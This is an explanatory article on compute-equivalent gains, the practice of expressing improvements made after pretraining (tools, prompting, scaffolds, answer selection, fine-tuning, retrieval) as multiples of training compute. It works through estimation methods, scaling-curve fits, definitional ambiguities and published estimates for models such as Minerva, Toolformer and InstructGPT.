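# Expressing post-training improvements in AI as multiples of training compute

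## Why improvements made after pretraining are compared with training compute

A compute-equivalent gain expresses an improvement to an AI model as a multiple of its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train it. Suppose a new way of wording questions raises a language model's score on a mathematics test as much as training the same kind of model with five times the compute would have. The compute-equivalent gain of the new wording on that test is 5. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) proposed the measure for what it called post-training enhancements, techniques that make a model better after its main training run. These techniques range from giving the model a calculator to a second round of training, and they improve different things, so the paper used training compute as a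 common unit for comparing them.

### One model from pretraining to use

Olmo 3 is a family of language models from the Allen Institute for AI, which published the data, code and intermediate versions for every stage of development. The larger model has 32 billion weights, the numbers that training adjusts. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes how the institute made it and what each stage required.

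Pretraining came first and used the most compute. In this stage, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a text, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the error. Olmo's first run covered 5.5 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers and code. It took 9.5 days on 512 graphics processors (GPUs) and another 35 days on 1,024. Two short stages followed, one rich in mathematics, code and instructions, and the other in long documents. This produced a base model, which continues a text fluently but has had little training in doing what a user asks.

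Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, has a rule of thumb for estimating the number of operations used in training. Running a model once over a token takes about two operations per weight, and training on that token takes three times as many, or about six. Multiplying six operations by 32 billion weights and 5.5 trillion tokens gives about 10^24 FLOP.

Post-training covers all the training after that. For the version of Olmo that reasons before it answers, post-training had three steps. The model first imitated worked solutions, then trained on pairs of better and worse answers, and then went through reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever led to well-scored attempts at problems. These steps took about nine days, partly because the team ran some of them several times to find good settings. Training and evaluation together lasted 56 days and would have cost $2.75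 million at $2 per GPU-hour. The team later continued the reinforcement learning for 21 days on 224 GPUs, which added roughly 8 percent to the GPU-hours in that estimate, and released the result as Olmo 3.1 Think.

Post-training had a large effect on some tests. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the base model scored 43.8 and Olmo 3.1 Think scored 96.2. Ettinger and colleagues used different test suites for base and finished models, so the difference is only a rough indication of the effect, but it is too large to be noise.

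Post-training no longer necessarily takes little compute, and its share of the total varies widely between models. *EngGPT2* (2026), the technical report on an open model of that name, lists about 235,000 GPU-hours for pretraining and 4,000 for post-training. The chips also ran far less efficiently during post-training, so its share of the operations was well under 1 percent. At the other extreme, Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* attributes 85 percent of that coding model's compute to additional training and reinforcement learning, on top of a base model that another company, Moonshot, had already pretrained.

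Developers train a model once, but it uses inference compute, the operations a trained model performs to answer or act, every time someone uses it. By the same rule of thumb, Olmo needs about 64 billion operations per token, so an answer with 10,000 tokens of reasoning takes about 6.4 × 10^14. About 1.6 billion such answers would use as much computation as the pretraining run. Inference compute is therefore negligible by comparison for one user with one hard problem, but it is a major expense for a company with hundreds of millions of users. A few of the enhancements that Davidson and colleagues surveyed multiply the computation per answer by 100, which would multiply that expense too.

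### What ten points on a test are worth

Researchers use benchmarks to track what models can do. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and the score is usually the percentage of tasks the model gets right. Points on one benchmark do not convert into points on another. Some benchmarks measure different quantities. For example, a test of text prediction may measure how low a probability the model gave to the actual text, while a test of arithmetic counts correct answers. Even when two benchmarks both use percentages, their tasks differ in how hard they are and how much that difficulty varies.

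Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put this into a formula. They fitted 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, to the curve

score = σ(α(C − D)),

where C is the capability of the model, D the difficulty of the benchmark, α a slope that reflects how spread out the difficulty of its tasks is, and σ the S-shaped function 1/(1 + e^−x), which runs from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50 percent.

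On a benchmark with a slope of 1, going from 50 to 60 percent requires 0.41 units of capability. Going from 85 to 95 percent, also a ten-point gain, requires 1.21 units, three times as much. Ho and colleagues estimate that the best models improve by about 0.55 units a year, so the first gain would take them nine months and the second more than two years. With a slope of 2, both would take half as long.

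C is hard to use as a common unit because nobody knows what one unit of it represents. GPT-5 scores about 2.6, which Ho and colleagues concede means little by itself. They also concede that a single number cannot really capture a model's abilities. Anthropic's Claude models, for example, did better than the formula predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that involves images.

A score also depends on how much work the tester lets the model do. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, mostly from the UK's AI Security Institute, gave models far more tokens per task than usual and let them submit repeatedly. The usual allowance on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, is about 64,000 tokens, and they allowed 5 million. Scores on that exam, hard mathematics and command-line tasks kept rising well beyond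 the usual limits, while scores on other benchmarks improved less. Newer models generally scored higher at the large budgets, so a test with a tight limit can hide part of the difference between an old model and a new one. A ten-point gain can be credited to an enhancement alone only if the two models being compared had the same allowance. Otherwise, the extra inference has to be counted as part of the enhancement.

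### The scaling curve

Training compute is a physical quantity, and developers can decide how much of it to buy. It is a useful yardstick for capability because of the scaling curve, the relation between training compute and performance within one family of models. When models of the same design are trained with increasing amounts of compute, their scores tend to rise together on very different kinds of tests. Scaling curves are normally plotted with compute on a logarithmic horizontal axis, where going from 10^23 to 10^24 operations covers the same distance as going from 10^24 to 10^25. Compute-equivalent gains are therefore given as factors ("five times") rather than amounts.

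The relation holds up reasonably well outside the laboratory. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) gathered results for some 7,000 model versions on six benchmarks. Many developers post-train the same base models with very different success, so the researchers estimated the score that only the top 2 percent of models exceed at each amount of pretraining compute, rather than the average. On every benchmark, that score followed an S-curve in the logarithm of compute. At 10^24 FLOP, it was 83 percent on a test of following instructions exactly, 54 percent on the hardest MATH problems and 42 percent on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

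Data from Zhang and colleagues also show that training compute predicts attainable scores more reliably on some benchmarks than on others. On four of the six benchmarks, curves fitted to older models came within about 2 percentage points of the intended coverage when applied to newer ones. In mathematics, the attainable score at a given level of compute kept rising. Base models were already close to the attainable score on tests of knowledge but far below it on mathematics and instruction following, where post-training therefore adds much more. Olmo 3.1 Think fits that pattern. With pretraining of about 10^24 FLOP, it scored 57.5 percent on GPQA, well above the 42 percent that Zhang and colleagues give for that budget, though its makers used their own test set-up and the model reasons at length before it answers.

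Davidson and colleagues chose training compute as their unit because the older research behind such curves found it to be a good proxy for general capability. More pretraining helps with translation, arithmetic and history at once, while a calculator helps only with arithmetic. They therefore warn that a gain of 5 on one benchmark does not make an enhancement as useful overall as five times the training compute.

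### The kinds of enhancement

Davidson and colleagues sorted the techniques of their day into five groups:

- Tools: the model looks up a fact in a web browser or does a sum on a calculator.
- Prompting: the user puts a solved example in front of the question, or asks the model to think step by step. The intermediate reasoning that the model then writes is its chain of thought.
- Scaffolds: software around the model calls it repeatedly, stores its notes and passes sub-tasks to further copies of it. AutoGPT, a popular program of 2023, turned GPT-4 into a simple agent in this way.
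- Choosing among answers: the model writes 100 solutions to a mathematics problem, a second model rates them, and the system submits the one with the highest rating.
- Fine-tuning data: developers train the model a little further on better material, such as detailed explanations by a larger model.

The groups overlap, since many scaffolds also generate several answers and pick one. They differ in when they use extra compute. Putting a worked example in the prompt makes each query longer without changing the weights. Fine-tuning on better data changes the weights once and may not increase the compute needed for each answer.

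A sixth kind, reasoning training, came later. It is post-training, mostly by reinforcement learning, that teaches a model to use long chains of thought without a special prompt. In *Evidence that recent AI gains are mostly from inference*, Ord dates the trend to late 2024 and says the growth of pretraining had stalled by then. He separates two quantities that began to grow together: the compute developers use for reinforcement learning and the compute the model uses for each answer. A reasoning model that beats its predecessor has usually had more of both, so it is hard to say how much each contributed.

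### Effective compute, and what the comparison claims

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by an estimate of how much more efficiently a developer uses it than in a reference year or with a reference method:

effective compute = efficiency gain × training compute.

A model trained with 10^24 FLOP and improved by a technique with a gain of 5 has an effective compute of 5 × 10^24 FLOP. On a graph of score against training compute, the technique shifts the scaling curve to the left, because the same score now takes a fifth of the training compute.

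Anson Ho, in a 2026 essay for Epoch AI, points out that this picture treats the old and new curves as parallel. If one curve is steeper, the factor changes with the amount of training compute, so a single number would be wrong at nearly every scale. He cites experiments comparing the transformer, the design behind current language models, with the older LSTM network. The transformer's advantage was 6.3-fold at 10^15 FLOP and 26-fold at 3 × 10^16.

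Forecasters want to express post-training improvements as multiples of training compute because a forecast that counts only the size of training runs will miss progress from other sources. Regulators have a related problem, since some rules apply only to models above a certain amount of training compute. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute used to train GPT-4 cost $50 million, and they found that fine-tuning usually costs less than 1 percent as much as pretraining, and sometimes less than 0.01 percent. At the lowest rate, fine-tuning such a model would cost less than $5,000, which many people who could never train one could afford.

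It is unclear how to interpret the claim that a technique is "worth ten times the training compute". It could be a measurement, if the technique and more training improve the same ability and someone has checked by training a model with ten times the compute. It could be a rough comparison that holds on some tests but not others, which is close to how Davidson and colleagues present their figures. Or it could be a category mistake, if the technique lets a model do something that more training could not. Davidson and colleagues describe an agent that searches the web, plans a synthesis and sends instructions to laboratory robots, but they give no compute-equivalent gain for it. A language model without that equipment cannot run the experiment, however much compute was used to train it.

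## How a compute-equivalent gain is defined and calculated

Davidson and colleagues define the compute-equivalent gain (CEG) of an enhancement, for one test and one family of models, in four steps:

1. Measure the score p of a model that has training compute C and no enhancement.
2. Measure the score p* of a model that has the same training compute C and the enhancement.
3. Estimate C′, the training compute with which a model would score p* without the enhancement.
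4. Divide the two amounts of compute: CEG = C′/C.

All the models should be compute-optimal, meaning that no other split of the same compute between model size and training data would have produced a better score. The first two steps are ordinary measurements. The third causes most of the problems with the number because it usually concerns a larger "plain" model, without the enhancement, that nobody has trained.

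C covers only the original training run. Davidson and colleagues separately report the compute used by the enhancement itself, such as fine-tuning or longer answers. This distinction hardly matters when fine-tuning takes 1 percent as much compute as pretraining, but it matters a great deal for a model like Cursor's Composer 2.5, for which later training took 85 percent of the total. The model's total training compute is nearly seven times its pretraining compute, so a CEG below that ratio on some test would mean that spending all the compute on pretraining would have worked at least as well.

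The idea of measuring performance in units of compute came from work on game-playing agents. Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023), in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, wanted to relate an agent's performance to its training compute, but game scores rise unevenly. In StarPilot, a shooting game, an agent needs some skill at aiming and dodging to score 5 or 10 points, and not much more to score 15 or 20. They therefore replaced the score with "intrinsic performance", the least training compute needed to reach that score with a model of any size in the family. A CEG is the intrinsic performance of the enhanced model divided by that of the plain model, both measured using the plain model family.

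For the most efficient models, intrinsic performance equals training compute by definition, so it cannot be used to predict what score more compute would produce, as *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) points out. That paper instead uses a variant of the Elo rating from chess, which rose linearly with the logarithm of compute. The CEG shares this drawback, since a CEG of 5 gives a distance along the compute axis, not the number of points gained.

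### Bounds from models that already exist

Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and used other researchers' published scores. Their simplest method is to find a small enhanced model that beats a larger unenhanced one from the same family. Matching the small model without the enhancement would take more training compute than the larger model used, so the larger model's training compute divided by the small model's is a lower bound on the CEG.

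One of their examples is Minerva, a version of Google's PaLM language model with further training on scientific papers. The smallest Minerva, with 8 billion parameters, outscored the original 540-billion-parameter PaLM on the MATH benchmark. Google had trained all the PaLM models on the same number of tokens, so their training compute was proportional to their size. The largest PaLM had therefore used about 67 times as much compute as the smallest, which puts the CEG at more than 67.

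How tight such a bound is depends on which models the developer trained. PaLM came in three sizes, with 8, 62 and 540 billion weights, so comparisons between them can only give bounds of about 8, 9 or 67. A true gain of 60 would appear as "more than 9", and a true gain of 5 would give no bound. When an enhanced model falls just short of the larger plain one, Davidson and colleagues use the ratio as a rough estimate rather than a bound.

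They also keep the highest result when several pairs of models are available on the same benchmark. The highest bound is the most informative one if the gain is the same at every scale, but if the gain varies, this rule selects the scale at which the technique did best.

### Reading the gain off a scaling curve

When published scores exist for plain models at three or more amounts of training compute, researchers can fit a scaling curve f to those scores and find the compute at which the curve reaches p*. The compute-equivalent gain is then CEG = f⁻¹(p*)/C, where f⁻¹ gives the compute needed to reach a given score.

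The simplest choice is a straight line on a logarithmic compute axis, score = a + b log₁₀(compute), where b is the number of points that a tenfold increase in compute buys. Subtracting the line's value at C from its value at C′ leaves p* − p = b log₁₀(C′/C), and therefore

CEG = 10^((p* − p)/b).

Suppose a hypothetical model trained with 10^24 FLOP scores 50 percent on a test, and a prompting technique raises its score to 59 percent. If a tenfold increase in training compute raises the score by 15 points, the technique's compute-equivalent gain is 10^(9/15), or about 4. If the tenfold increase adds only 5 points, the same nine-point improvement is equivalent to about 63 times the compute. If it adds only 1 point, the improvement is equivalent to a billion times the compute, or a training run of 10^33 FLOP.

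The technique had the same effect in all three cases. A huge CEG may therefore show that extra training compute does little for that test, rather than that the technique is powerful. The slope is also in the exponent, so small errors in it cause large errors in the CEG. If the slope is 5 points, plus or minus one, the CEG could be anything from 32 to 178.

Several of Davidson and colleagues' estimates show this with real data. On HotpotQA, a question-answering test, an elaborate agent scaffold scored 39 points more than a simpler one. GPT-4 had beaten GPT-3.5 by 15 points on the same test, and they guessed that GPT-4 used ten times as much training compute. This gives the elaborate scaffold a compute-equivalent gain of 10^(39/15), or about 400. They call the figure very uncertain. The calculation extends a line through only two points to more than twice the distance between them.

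A fitted line gives Minerva a compute-equivalent gain of 1,700 on MATH, where the lower bound was 67. Adding majority voting, in which the model writes many solutions and submits the most common answer, raises the estimate to 1,200,000. On GSM8K, an easier set of mathematics problems, the estimate for Minerva with majority voting is 6. Davidson and colleagues thought some of these values were implausibly high and suspected that the straight-line fit was the cause.

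The formula can also underestimate a gain. On Aqua, a test of algebra problems, an Anthropic model with 175 billion weights did worse than one with 52 billion. The fitted line therefore sloped downwards, and the calculation gave chain-of-thought prompting a CEG of 0.05, equivalent to cutting training compute by 95 percent. The prompting actually raised the larger model's score by more than ten points, and Davidson and colleagues call the estimate meaningless.

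### What an S-curve changes

Percentages cannot go on rising in a straight line, so an S-curve, or sigmoid, usually fits benchmark scores better. For a sigmoid that runs from 0 to 100 percent, the formula keeps its form, but each score has to be converted to its log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)):

CEG = 10^((log-odds of p* − log-odds of p)/k),

where k is the rise in log-odds for a tenfold increase in compute. With k = 0.6, the curve climbs at 15 points per tenfold increase in the middle, like the first line above. Going from 50 to 59 percent is again worth a factor of 4. Going from 88 to 97 is worth about 300, and going from 90 to 99 about 10,000. No amount of compute reaches 100. The curve is symmetrical, so going from 1 to 10 percent is also worth about 10,000.

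On a multiple-choice test with four options, guessing scores 25 percent on average, so the curve levels off at 25 percent rather than at zero. Suppose an enhancement raises a score from 27 to 36 percent. With the same midpoint slope of 15 points per tenfold increase in compute, the CEG is about 200 if the curve levels off at 25 percent and about 5 if it levels off at zero.

A straight line fitted to the steep middle of the curve undervalues a technique that raises an already high score. A line fitted to the flat bottom and extended upwards overvalues a technique that takes a model into the steep middle. This overvaluation may explain much of Minerva's figure of 1,200,000, since MATH was one of the hardest tests for the plain PaLM models.

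Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (Ho and Berg, 2025) shows how much data the sigmoid method needs. Ho and Berg fitted a sigmoid to the scores and estimated pretraining compute of OpenAI's GPT models, found the compute at which the curve reached a reasoning model's score, and divided that compute by the compute of the reasoning model's presumed base model. They could not do the same for the Qwen, DeepSeek or Grok families, which had too few data points, or for Gemini, whose training compute they could not estimate.

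The GPT curve is probably too steep, which makes the CEG too low. It relates the models' scores to compute alone, although later GPT models had better algorithms and data as well as more compute. Ho and Berg add that a very large C′ may be purely hypothetical, because there is not enough text to train a model of that size in the ordinary way.

### Compute needed and compute saved

The gain can be defined as how much more compute a plain model would need to match the enhanced one, or as how much less compute an enhanced model would need to match the plain one. Davidson and colleagues use the first definition but consider the second equally valid.

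Some research treats the extra compute needed to match an improvement and the compute saved by using it as the same measure. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* defines the CEG as the additional compute needed without an improvement, then explains a CEG of 2 as reaching the same result with half the compute. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) also switches from the first measure to the second.

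The switch is harmless if the enhancement shifts the whole scaling curve along the compute axis by a constant factor. If that factor is 5, a plain model always needs five times the compute of an enhanced model to match its performance, so an enhanced model can always match a plain one with a fifth of the compute.

If the curves are not parallel, the definitions disagree. Suppose that each tenfold increase in compute adds 10 points to the plain score and 20 points to the enhanced score:

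| Training compute (FLOP) | Plain score | Enhanced score | Factor by which a plain model would need more | Factor by which an enhanced model could use less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | 40 | 40 | 1 | 1 |
| 10^24 | 50 | 60 | 10 | 3.2 |
| 10^25 | 60 | 80 | 100 | 10 |

At 10^24 FLOP, the technique is worth a factor of 10 by one definition and 3.2 by the other. The 10 in the last row and the 10 in the row above it describe the same gap between the curves, since a score of 60 takes 10^24 FLOP with the technique and 10^25 without it. The two definitions assign that gap to different models. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, a 2026 essay, avoids the ambiguity by defining the CEG as the ratio of compute at a stated level of performance.

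A technique that adds the same number of points at every scale is not necessarily equivalent to the same multiple of compute at every scale. It is equivalent if the score rises in a straight line with the logarithm of compute. On the S-curve above, however, a nine-point gain was equivalent to 4 times the compute in the middle and 300 times near the top.

The two definitions differ most for distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. The 2026 essay from Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of its teacher's performance with 3 percent of the training compute. By the second definition, that is a saving of about thirty times. But if the largest existing model was trained with 10^25 FLOP, developers can't use distillation to build a better model with the same amount of compute, because they have no better teacher to copy. By the first definition,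 the gain at that scale is therefore about 1. The usual count also overstates the saving because it leaves out the compute that went into the teacher.

### A measured case in which the factor grows

Researchers have measured both curves for the change from LSTM networks to transformers. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small networks of both designs, with between 1.6 million and 29 million weights, on the same web text. They then compared the networks' loss, a measure of error in predicting the next token. The Epoch AI essay's factors of 6.3 and 26 come from this experiment and are the gaps at losses of 5.3 and 4.4, respectively. The factor at a given loss is approximate, even though the researchers controlled both designs. An appendix to the paper gives 7.9 instead of 6.3, and using individual training runs instead of fitted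 curves gives 5.9.

Both designs followed the formula

loss − 1.9 = A × C^(−α),

where 1.9 is the part of the error that no model can remove. For the transformer, A was 86.2 and α was 0.093. For the LSTM, A was 39.7 and α was 0.067. Because the exponents differ, the curves diverge, and the two definitions give different answers. At 3 × 10^16 FLOP, these values imply that an LSTM would need about 23 times the compute to match a transformer, while a transformer could match an LSTM with about a tenth. At 10^15 FLOP, the factors are about 6 and 4. Each further tenfold increase in compute multiplies the first factor by about 2.4 and the second by about 1.9.

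This comparison relies partly on extrapolation. According to the Epoch AI essay, the LSTM runs used less than 10^17 FLOP, but an LSTM would need about 7 × 10^17 FLOP to match the transformer at 3 × 10^16. Applying the comparison to the largest models in use means extending the curves much further. Gundlach and colleagues' estimate of the total efficiency gain by 2023 ranged from 485× to 35,860× when they varied the difference between the two exponents by 25 percent either way and kept the LSTM's measured loss at 10^16 FLOP fixed.

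*Algorithmic progress in language models* had earlier used historical data to estimate the transformer's advantage as a single factor of 7.2, with a 95 percent interval from 3.3 to 45.7. That interval contains both 6.3 and 26, which would be unsurprising if the data mixed models from scales at which the true factor differed.

The choice of baseline affects the apparent trend as well as the size of the gain. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large transformers that all use the same mixture-of-experts design, in which only part of the network processes each token. Only the size of the models changes, not the algorithm, yet the models' CEG grows by about 63 percent a year when measured against LSTMs. Measured against ordinary transformers, it does not grow, because Gundlach and colleagues assume a constant factor of 2.

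Researchers know much less about how the gains from post-training enhancements change with scale. Chain-of-thought prompting tends to help larger models more, so Davidson and colleagues calculated each CEG only at the scale used in the original research. According to Forethought, nobody has produced a clean curve of CEG against training compute for reasoning training. Forethought argues that the gain from reasoning training probably grows with scale, because reinforcement learning needs some successful attempts to reinforce and weak models produce too few. Other gains may shrink as scale increases. Forethought cites research which found that filtering training data helps small training runs, but that with enough compute it is best not to filter at all.

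### Weak, mismatched and selected baselines

If the plain model was trained inefficiently, the CEG of an enhancement is overestimated. PaLM's largest version, for example, had 540 billion weights but only 780 billion training tokens, about 1.4 per weight, while a common rule for compute-optimal training is 20. A better-balanced model with the same compute would have scored higher, so the small enhanced models that beat PaLM did not necessarily beat the best model that could be trained with 67 times their compute. Davidson and colleagues conclude that they overestimated the CEG of chain-of-thought prompting for this reason. When they repeated the calculation with the Anthropic models, which they expected to be better balanced, the CEG was between 1.2 and 2 on seven of eight tests, though those tests also involved less mathematics. The CEG is underestimated if the small model was trained on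 more data than is optimal for its size, because C is then larger than it needed to be.

Poor training settings can do as much damage as too little data. Gundlach and colleagues first trained one of their LSTMs with the recommended amount of dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, and got a loss of 6.5. Without dropout, the loss was 5.9. On their fitted LSTM curve, that difference is equivalent to about eight times the training compute, more than the transformer's entire 6.3-fold advantage at small scale. They warn that LSTMs have had far less tuning than transformers and that better settings might narrow the gap further. Hilton and colleagues likewise found that their fitted exponents depended heavily on well-chosen settings, above all the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights.

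Comparing models from different families adds another source of error, because they differ in more than compute and enhancement. This affects two of the thirteen estimates by Davidson and colleagues. One is for Orca, a 13-billion-weight model fine-tuned on explanations written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Orca roughly matched ChatGPT on a range of tests. OpenAI had not disclosed ChatGPT's training compute, so Davidson and colleagues assumed it was between 4 and 24 times Orca's and took the geometric midpoint, about 10, as the CEG. The estimate therefore depends mostly on a guess about ChatGPT's compute. Ho and Berg had a similar problem with OpenAI's o3, whose base model could have been GPT-4o or GPT-4.1.

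The choice of tests tends to raise published figures, because people who invent a technique have reason to report the benchmarks on which it does well. Davidson and colleagues suspect that these researchers are also more likely to include a larger plain model, which provides the data for a CEG, when the comparison is flattering. Toolformer, a model with access to several tools, had a CEG above 20 on mathematics and no clear gain in translation, even though one of its tools was a translator. Gundlach and colleagues found a similar pattern in pretraining research, where papers that proposed an improvement estimated significantly larger gains than later papers that used it as one baseline among several.

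Most of these biases would disappear in a controlled experiment that ran one family of compute-optimal models, with and without the enhancement, on tests chosen in advance. Epoch AI did something close to this for pretraining algorithms, using a version of GPT-2 scaled down to 165 million weights and comparing the compute needed to reach the same loss. The same check on a large model after post-training would take far more compute. Confirming a claimed CEG of 10 for a model the size of Olmo 3 would require pretraining a plain model with about 10^25 FLOP, ten times as much as the original run.

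## Estimates for prompting, tools, fine-tuning and answer selection

The 2023 survey by Davidson and colleagues was the first systematic attempt to compare many post-training enhancements on one scale. None of the models in it had gone through reasoning training. In the table, "one-time cost" is the fine-tuning compute as a share of the original training compute, and "inference cost" is relative to the same model without the technique.

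| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost | Inference cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer (calculator, search and other tools) | over 20 on facts, arithmetic and dates; none on translation | 0.1% | 1× |
| WebGPT (web browser) | over 13 on open-ended questions | 0.01% | 1× |
| RETRO (text retrieval) | over 43 on one text-prediction test; almost none on two others | under 3.3% | under 1.1× |
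| Few-shot prompting (solved examples in the prompt) | over 26 on SuperGLUE; about 2 on two others | none | 5× to 50× |
| Chain-of-thought prompting | about 9 on several tests; 1.2 to 2 on most later data | none | up to 10× |
| Verifier that picks from 100 answers | over 26 on GSM8K | 0.05% | 200× |
| Verifier trained on every step | about 8 on MATH, compared with an ordinary verifier | 0.001% | 1× |
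| Minerva (cleaned scientific papers) | about 5 on science; over 67 on hard mathematics | 10% | 1× |
| Orca (explanations by a larger model) | about 10 | 2.5% | 1× |
| InstructGPT (human demonstrations and ratings) | over 3,900 on following instructions; over 130 on three other tests; little or none on many | 0.3% | 1× |

Most of the techniques had a compute-equivalent gain (CEG) above 5, although fine-tuning usually took less than 1 percent of the original training compute. Techniques with larger gains tended to need more compute for fine-tuning or inference. These compute figures leave out human labour. For the verifier trained on every step, people judged 800,000 reasoning steps, which would take more than 1,100 hours at five seconds each, while the compute used was only 0.001 percent of the original training compute.

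### Tools and retrieval

Toolformer is a model with about 6 billion weights, fine-tuned to call a calculator, a question-answering system, a search engine, a translator and a calendar. Pretraining took about 1.5 × 10^22 FLOP, and fine-tuning took about 10^19. On tests of factual knowledge, arithmetic and dates, Toolformer beat GPT-3, which had used 20 times as much training compute. On general question answering, it beat OPT, which had used about seven times as much. Toolformer showed no clear gain in translation, so any overall CEG for it would depend on the mix of questions.

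The figure of 13 for WebGPT measures the gain from training on more demonstrations of browser use, rather than the gain from having a browser. OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 6,200 demonstrations of people using a browser to answer questions. Using eight times as many demonstrations helped more than enlarging the model 13-fold, from 13 to 175 billion weights. When WebGPT also wrote several answers and submitted the one with the best rating, its CEG was above 220 on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions.

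RETRO looks up stored passages that resemble the text the model is working on and feeds them to the model. Its CEG was 43 on Wikipedia articles and between 8 and 17 on general web text, with almost no gain on two other tests.

Fang, Voice and colleagues (2025), in *Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time is a Compute Multiplier*, measured the effect of retrieval in a controlled experiment. They pretrained five models with between 6.4 and 77.8 billion weights, then let each model look up passages in the datasets used for pretraining. To calculate the CEG, they fitted an S-curve to the models' scores without retrieval on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects.

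| Training compute (FLOP) | Plain score (%) | Score with retrieval (%) | CEG |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 × 10^21 | 48.7 | 60.6 | 5.3 |
| 1.9 × 10^22 | 60.2 | 69.4 | 7.2 |
| 7.0 × 10^22 | 66.2 | 74.1 | 4.7 |
| 1.7 × 10^23 | 71.1 | 77.8 | 4.2 |
| 7.3 × 10^23 | 76.3 | 81.9 | 2.9 |

The average CEG is 4.9. Only the last CEG requires extending the curve well beyond the trained models. The decline with scale is partly noise. The curve predicts 77.7 percent for the largest plain model, which scored 76.3. This shortfall makes the gain from retrieval look smaller. Reading both scores off the curve gives CEGs of 7.8, 4.9, 4.3, 4.0 and 3.9, which level off as the models grow.

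Fang and colleagues checked whether the gain came from the models finding the exam questions in the datasets. About 14 percent of MMLU appeared there, but removing the overlapping documents barely changed the gain. The benefit also didn't depend on new information, since a collection about the size of what each model had seen in pretraining worked almost as well on MMLU. Pretraining had evidently not used much of the information in those documents. The average CEG was 6.2 in science and mathematics, compared with 2.5 in the humanities.

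Whether retrieval helps large models more than small ones depends on how researchers measure the benefit. In *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained models with between 30 million and 3 billion weights and expressed the benefit of retrieval as an equivalent number of extra pretraining tokens. Retrieval raised the probability given to the right answer most in small, briefly trained models, but it raised accuracy on multiple-choice tests most in larger models trained for longer. Training the largest model took at most 1.8 × 10^21 FLOP, about a third as much as the smallest in the study by Fang and colleagues, so the two studies cover different parts of the scaling curve.

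More documents can also make up for a smaller model. *Less LLM, More Documents* (Ning, Kong and colleagues, 2025) tested Qwen3 models that all used retrieval. A model with 4 billion weights and twice the original number of documents to search scored 44.2 on a set of real Google queries, while one with 8 billion weights and the original collection scored 42.4. If the developer trained both on the same number of tokens, doubling the collection was worth slightly more than twice the training compute. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion weights, needed six to ten times as many documents to match the next larger model. Beyond four or five times the original collection, further gains were mostly too small to distinguish from noise.

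### Prompting

Chain-of-thought prompting originally meant putting a few worked examples in the prompt, with the reasoning written out. On two sets of math word problems and a test about sports, this improved the 62-billion-weight PaLM more than enlarging it to 540 billion weights did. The ratio of the sizes gives a CEG of about 9. The CEG was above 67 on a task of joining letters from several words, and smaller on most other tests.

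Davidson and colleagues repeated the calculation with Anthropic models and found a CEG of 1.2 on MMLU, 1.3 on a logic test and 2 on HellaSwag, where the model picks the most plausible continuation of a text. The earlier figures were higher partly because the PaLM baseline was weak. The tasks also differed, since PaLM's large gains came mostly on problems that take several steps of arithmetic or symbol manipulation, while most of the later tests depend more on knowledge and judging which answer is plausible. It is impossible to say how much each reason contributed, because Aqua, the only mathematical test in the later data, gave no usable estimate.

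Worked examples help newer models much less. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) compared prompts with and without them on GSM8K and MATH, using models such as Qwen2.5-72B. Overall, the examples brought little or no improvement, so their CEG on these tests was close to 1. Examples written by stronger models worked better than traditional ones, and in a few cases beat prompts without examples.

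Chains of thought are still useful, but developers now fine-tune models to write them. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the method works in increasingly small models. Training now provides much of what a prompt added to PaLM, so the 2023 estimates cannot be applied to a current model as if it lacked that training.

### Fine-tuning

Minerva's extra training used 118 gigabytes of scientific papers. Minerva's developers kept the mathematical notation, much of which is lost in ordinary cleaning of web text. The smallest Minerva beat the largest PaLM on both MATH and a set of university course problems. On two easier tests, the middle-sized Minerva fell just short of the largest PaLM, which puts the CEG below 9.

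The straight-line fits gave these estimates with and without majority voting:

| Test | Fine-tuning alone | With majority voting | Implied factor for voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 1,700 | 1,200,000 | about 700 |
| University course problems | 67 | 2,400 | 36 |
| MMLU, science and mathematics | 5 | 12 | 2.4 |
| GSM8K | 5 | 6 | 1.2 |

Davidson and colleagues had good reason to doubt the highest values. Even for the smallest PaLM, a factor of 1,200,000 would mean a training run about 18,000 times as large as the biggest PaLM's, and no data exist near that scale. The implied factors for majority voting also range from 1.2 to 700, although the procedure is the same on every test. Fang and colleagues estimate a factor of 2.1 on MMLU, so the 700 probably reflects the line fitted to MATH more than the effect of voting.

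OpenAI made InstructGPT by fine-tuning GPT-3 on about 13,000 human demonstrations, then using reinforcement learning to make it produce answers that people would rate highly. Davidson and colleagues estimated a CEG of 30 for the demonstrations and 130 for the reinforcement learning, and multiplied them to get 3,900, the highest figure for InstructGPT. The largest GPT-3 in the comparison had only about 130 times the training compute of the smallest, so no GPT-3 model without the extra training was large enough to confirm the combined figure. The comparison also scored models by how often people preferred their answers, which is what the training optimised. On many standard language tests, InstructGPT improved little or not at all.

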